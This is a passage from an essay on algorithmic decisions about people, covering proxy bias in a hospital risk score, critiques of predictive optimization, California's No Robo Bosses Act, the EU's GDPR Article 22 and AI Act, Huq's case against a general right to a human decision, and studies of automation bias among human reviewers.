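All these contests had a clear outcome to predict. Many institutions want to know something that nobody records, so they predict a proxy instead. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, and showed how badly using a proxy can go wrong.

The extra care was for patients with complex health needs. The program estimated how much each patient would cost the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an audit of its accuracy would have found little wrong.

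But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for the extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. American health care spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting treatment. The program therefore gave lower priority to people who had already received too little care.

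If equally sick patients had had an equal chance of selection, the Black share of those selected automatically would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The hospital's doctors made the final choice of whom to enrol, but corrected only a small part of the problem. The bias fell by 84 per cent when the researchers and the program's maker changed the program's target from cost to a measure that combined cost and health.

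The researchers could make this correction without understanding any individual patient, but they had to understand why sick people might cost little. They could not have learned that from the program's accuracy.

### The case against predictive optimization

Some critics think that such failures are typical. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, use "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. Software that applies a fixed rule for welfare payments doesn't count, because people wrote the rule. They raise seven objections:

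| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. | One student is likely to drop out because he is failing, another because he is moving to a different city. |
| The program predicts a proxy. | Arrests stand in for crimes. |
| The people it judges differ from those it learned from. | In some places that use a national pre-trial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data. |
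| Lives are hard to predict. | A hospital tool for detecting the risk of sepsis did much worse in an independent test than its maker had claimed. |
| Adjusting the software can't cure unequal results for different groups. | COMPAS raises more false alarms about Black defendants. |
| Proper appeals would use up the savings from automation. | The Dutch authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud. |
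| People change their behaviour to suit the score. | COMPAS asks defendants whether some people deserve rough treatment, and they can guess the best answer. |

Wang and colleagues looked for these faults in eight systems, including a hiring tool, a life insurance score and COMPAS. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every system. For the life insurance score, all the evidence was partial, meaning it came from similar systems or from the researchers' own analysis. They conclude that people should regard any such system as illegitimate until its developers have answered the objections. The demand is weaker when little is at stake, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday.

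Human judges have most of the same faults as algorithms. A judge who sets bail also predicts how defendants will behave, has also learned from past arrests, and doesn't know what the defendants she jailed would have done if released. Job applicants try to impress interviewers as well as software. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing judges' bail decisions with an algorithm could cut the number of people in jail before trial by 40 per cent and reduce racial disparity, without increasing crime. That estimate comes from an analysis of past cases, not an experiment, and it depends on crime and race being the only things that matter in a bail decision.

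Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on both the bail and the health-cost studies, adds that human bias is harder to detect and correct than algorithmic bias. In 2004 he and Marianne Bertrand reported that employers preferred applicants with typically white names, which they had tested by sending out about 5,000 fictitious applications. But nobody could use the finding to change the behaviour of thousands of recruiters. With the health-cost program, the researchers could analyse the scores directly and then help to change the formula.

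This is a strong argument for programs that outsiders can examine, but a weaker one for COMPAS, whose maker keeps the details of its model secret. A judge can also hide her real reasons, or not know them, but she usually has to state some in public, and a higher court can overturn her decision. Courts may therefore do better than software on appeals, but neither has a clear advantage on most of the other objections.

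Wang and colleagues suggest alternatives to both prediction and human judgement, including simple published rules and a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's accident risk. An age limit is a crude predictor, but everyone knows what it requires. Even if the predictions were more accurate, families could no longer plan for when a child would be allowed to drive, and living in a poor neighbourhood might count against an applicant.

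The first objection in the table gives the best reason to think that some decisions require understanding. A college that has only a risk score may offer tutoring to a student who is moving away. To choose well, it needs to know why each student is likely to leave, and it could ask them. Even if nobody understood the students' reasons, a randomised trial could show which kinds of help keep them enrolled. But someone would first have to think of help worth testing, and it helps to know what the students are struggling with.

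## Laws that require a human to decide

No law requires a college to ask a student why they are leaving, but legislators now require a person to take part in some other decisions. On 30 September 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which will stop employers from dismissing or disciplining employees on the basis of software alone. There are better grounds for such laws than the one many people see in them, that machines shouldn't make decisions about people because they can't understand them. But the evidence on whether human reviewers catch software's mistakes is discouraging.

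### What the California act requires

The act takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text printed in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) defines an "automated decision system" as a program that uses statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that assists or replaces human judgement in decisions that materially affect people. An employer may not rely "solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer who relies on it "primarily" must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the decision, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The act defines neither "solely" nor "primarily".

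The reviewer may consult personnel files, managers' evaluations, samples of work, colleagues or witnesses. But the act also allows corroboration from the same data that produced the output. If software flags an employee for nine absences, a reviewer who confirms that the time cards show nine absences has arguably done enough. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a stricter draft from April 2026 required the employer to order an independent investigation whenever a system had even assisted the decision.

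CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* described the act as a ban on "relying on AI to decide to fire someone". This overstates the act, because an employer may still let software choose whom to dismiss as long as a person then confirms the choice.

The act covers employees of private companies and of state and local government. It doesn't cover independent contractors, such as many app-based drivers, and it doesn't apply to hiring or promotion. Unions can waive it in a collective agreement that offers its own protection from algorithmic management, and some aerospace and defence work is exempt. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, with a penalty of $500 per violation. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which includes the earlier drafts, shows that lawmakers removed a provision allowing workers to sue employers themselves.

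Much of this narrowing goes back to October 2025, when Newsom vetoed an earlier No Robo Bosses Act, SB 7. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports his objection that the bill would impose "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". According to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), SB 7 would have covered contractors and virtually all employment decisions, and would usually have required notice before an employer used a system. The new act requires notice only after the employer has used it.

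Separate privacy regulations in California define human involvement more strictly. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the software's output, consider it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that use automated decision-making must comply by 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice* (2025).

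### Two credit scores and Article 22

The European Union has had a broader rule since 2018. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

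The word "solely" causes the same difficulty here as in California. A German bank refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after the credit agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that its clients made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) disagreed, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the result. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the agency would not be making the decision and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had arrived at the score.

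Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on the German court's factual finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. By the same reasoning, if an employer's managers approved nearly every dismissal that a program recommended, their signatures would not be enough for the dismissals to count as human decisions.

A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of her credit score. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that score from her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

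The EU's AI Act goes further and bans one kind of prediction. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has prohibited using AI to assess the risk that someone will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Recital 42 cites the presumption of innocence and gives nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. For example, they can have a program sort the evidence after a witness has named a suspect. The word "solely" limits this ban too, so a program that also uses a person's criminal record may fall outside it, although the Act then treats the program as high-risk.

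High-risk systems also include software for hiring and dismissing people, scoring their credit and marking their exams. Whoever uses such a system will have to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and its design must help those people stay aware that they may rely on it too much. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules.

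### Whether a decider must understand the person

The argument that many people read into these laws has two premises:

1. A decision about a person is legitimate only if whoever makes it understands that person.
2. AI can't understand people.

If both premises are true, AI must never decide about people. Most of the debate concerns the second, but the first is at least as doubtful.

A tax inspector needs to know a plumber's income and expenses to calculate what he owes. If she also understood his lifelong fear of poverty and reduced his bill because of it, other plumbers would have good reason to complain. Exam boards even hide candidates' names from examiners, because an examiner who knew a candidate might let that affect the mark.

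Before the United States outlawed the practice in the 1970s, lenders often discounted a married woman's income because they assumed she would soon leave work to have children. They thought they understood her situation, but a formula that ignored sex and marriage would have treated her better. Credit scores, however, are based on the assumption that a person will behave like others with similar characteristics, which can be unfair to someone whose circumstances are unusual.

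A defender of the first premise could correctly reply that someone had to understand people to write good tax rules or a fair exam. The hospital program that treated low spending as a sign of good health shows what can happen without that understanding. But writing a rule requires understanding how people in general live, and it doesn't follow that whoever applies the rule must understand each taxpayer.

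A better premise is that the decider must know whatever the legal standard makes relevant. Calculating a tax bill requires figures, while deciding whether to cancel a penalty because of hardship requires knowing why the taxpayer paid late, and perhaps how the situation looked to them at the time. Some decisions therefore require interpretive understanding, but many don't, so it doesn't follow that AI must never decide.

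The laws don't rely on the argument. The CJEU explained that Article 22 protects people against the particular risks of automated processing, such as errors and discrimination. Article 22 also permits fully automated decisions in some cases, which would make no sense if such decisions were always illegitimate. The Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote California's act, published a case for it in which the senator insists that AI must remain a tool under human control and a union leader appeals to the dignity of work. A French law from 1978 comes closer to the popular argument. It barred courts from using an automated profile of someone's personality as the basis for a decision that involved judging that person's behaviour.

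### Other grounds, and Huq's doubts about them

A dismissed employee can complain on several grounds that don't depend on whether anyone understood her. The employer may have given her no reasons for the decision or no way to contest it, or may have judged her by what other people do. Perhaps no one is answerable for the decision, which was one of Weizenbaum's worries.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers most of these complaints and thinks that none justifies a general right to have a human decide. He points out that governments often act without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court, for example, turns down most cases without explaining why. He adds that machine decisions do have reasons behind them, which people supplied when they chose what the program should predict and which data it should learn from.

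That answer is incomplete because it gives reasons for using the program, while an employee wants to know why it picked her. But software can often show which of her data affected the result, as the Austrian ruling may require. This ground supports a right to an explanation, whether a person or a program makes the decision.

Holding someone answerable doesn't require a human to decide every case either. A legislature could make employers fully liable for what their software does, as they are for a faulty machine on the factory floor. It could also require a named manager to defend the choice of software. If a bad formula leads to forty dismissals, one manager who has to justify them all may be easier to hold to account than forty managers who each signed one form.

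The case for having a human decide is strongest when someone contests a decision. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when a conscientious official investigated. Nobody can foresee everything that might be wrong with a file, so people need to be able to raise objections that the software's designers didn't anticipate. Language models might eventually interpret such objections well, but the official could also change the result. Huq suggests that the argument over human decisions is about when people become involved, since people design and train every system. A right of appeal to a person would involve people at the stage where they are most useful.

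An example of the demand to be treated as an individual comes from England in 2020, when the government cancelled school exams. The exams regulator adjusted teachers' predicted A-level grades partly on the basis of each school's past results, and lowered about 39 per cent of them. A gifted student at a weak school could lose a university place because of how earlier students had done. After protests, the government used the teachers' grades instead. The share of top grades then rose from about a quarter to well over a third, so the teachers, who knew the students, had not been very reliable judges either.

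Huq uses an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to explain what is wrong with such evidence. A laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes it is blue now because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes it is blue because she sees it. If the screen turns out not to be blue, the owner has been unlucky, but the friend should question her eyesight. Her belief depended on what the screen showed, while the owner would have believed the same thing whatever it showed.

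Huq accepts that the difference can matter when a decision assigns responsibility for something in the past, but not when the decision is a prediction. An employer who dismisses a cashier because people with her profile often steal is like the owner. An employer who dismisses her because a recording shows her taking the money is like the friend, even if software found the recording. Whether she is treated as an individual therefore depends on the evidence, and a human manager who relies on the profile wrongs her as much as software would. The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiling fits this principle well, although Huq's exception for predictions would count against the ban.

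Huq also doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. A welfare claimant may find it humiliating to explain her failings to a powerful stranger, and the stranger may dislike her. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which at a minimum means one made by software that meets good technical standards and doesn't rely on flawed data. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) takes up his broader suggestion that people should have a right to better decisions, whether by humans or machines.

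Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to using human flaws as a defense of machines. They argue that deciding about humans involves special emotional and moral considerations. Huq's view is closer to theirs than it first appears, because he thinks machines are unsuitable for now wherever a decision has an ethical component. Decisions to dismiss someone often do. Software can count absences, but a person has to judge whether nine absences during a divorce justify dismissal.

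### How well people check algorithms

All of these laws assume that a human reviewer will catch mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveys 40 policies that call for people to oversee government software. Green concludes that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight. The requirement can also make a faulty program look safe, and it lets agencies and software companies blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

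Working conditions can make it easier for human reviewers to agree with an algorithm than to disagree. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green as saying that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule". AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. Under the plan, an AI tool analyses the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommends a decision. A human referee who agrees just signs it, but one who disagrees has to revise the document, and the department then investigates the discrepancy.

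In 2020 Huq found no strong evidence that people defer too readily to machine learning, a tendency known as automation bias. More evidence has appeared since, including a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms. The radiologists could see each image throughout, along with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

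Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) found something similar in recruitment. They asked 528 people to choose between job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90 per cent of the time. A human reviewer added to correct this bias would mostly have approved the biased recommendations.

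Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found a different result in three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a decision after seeing a prediction and other information that cast doubt on it. They followed the prediction no more often when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. So the tendency to defer may have less to do with computers than with receiving someone else's answer before forming one's own.

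In a pooled analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), people working with AI did on average about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were more accurate than the AI on their own, and to worsen them when people were less accurate. This suggests when human review helps, and it fits the evidence on risk scores. Most bail judges made things worse by overruling an algorithm, but child-welfare workers who had other information about a family could tell when a score was wrong.

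Green proposes that before adopting a program, an agency should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review both. This requirement would have exposed the weakness in Nevada's plan, since the department could have tested whether referees notice planted errors in a five-minute review. Meeting it would cost more than adding a signature line, and a small employer could hardly do it alone.

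### One dismissal, from score to appeal

Suppose that the friend who cancels dinners worked in a Californian insurance office and lost her job in March 2028. All the details are invented. A program gave each employee an attendance score from 0 to 100 and recommended dismissing anyone who scored above 80. She had missed nine afternoons in six months and scored 86. On five of those afternoons she was taking her father to hospital, on legally protected family leave that her employer had approved. On the other four she was also at the hospital, but had told nobody because she hates asking for help.

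The software has treated nine absences as a sign of unreliability. Since the employer relies primarily on the score, somebody has to corroborate it, and the result depends on how far that person looks:

| What the reviewer checks | What the reviewer finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The time cards behind the score | Nine absences | The score is arguably corroborated |
| Her personnel file as well | Five absences were approved leave | The score is misleading, so the employer may not use it |
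| Her own account as well | She had the same reason for the other four | Someone has to judge whether to excuse them |

The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives a similar example, in which the reviewer opens the file and discovers the leave. The mistake is realistic. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports that Meta employees have complained that AI tools disproportionately selected for dismissal people who had taken medical leave.

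If the reviewer checks only the time cards, the employer dismisses the employee. It must tell her in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the output, and give her someone to contact. She can then request a description of her own data. When the description lists nine absences, she can see that five shouldn't have counted.

The act gives her no right to appeal to the employer. She can complain to the Labor Commissioner. Once there is proof that the employer used the software for the decision, the employer must show that it complied or didn't rely primarily on the score. She can't sue under this act, but she could probably sue under the laws that protect family leave. The privacy regulations may help her more. A reviewer who ignored her file hasn't considered the other relevant information, so a business covered by the regulations would generally have to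 offer her either a way to opt out of the automated decision or an appeal to a person who can overturn it.

In the EU, the score itself would probably count as an automated decision if the managers almost always followed it. The employer would then need one of the three exceptions in Article 22. If it relied on the contract or her consent, she could insist that a person intervene and hear her side.

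To do better than the software, the reviewer has to know what the score counts, have some information that could contradict it, and be free to reject it. A reviewer who has never met her could correct the first mistake by reading her personnel file. The other four afternoons are harder, because the reviewer can learn about them only by asking her in a way that lets her admit she needed help. That takes some interpretive understanding of a person who values her independence, and much longer than five minutes. But she already knows everything the reviewer needs to find out, and could say it.
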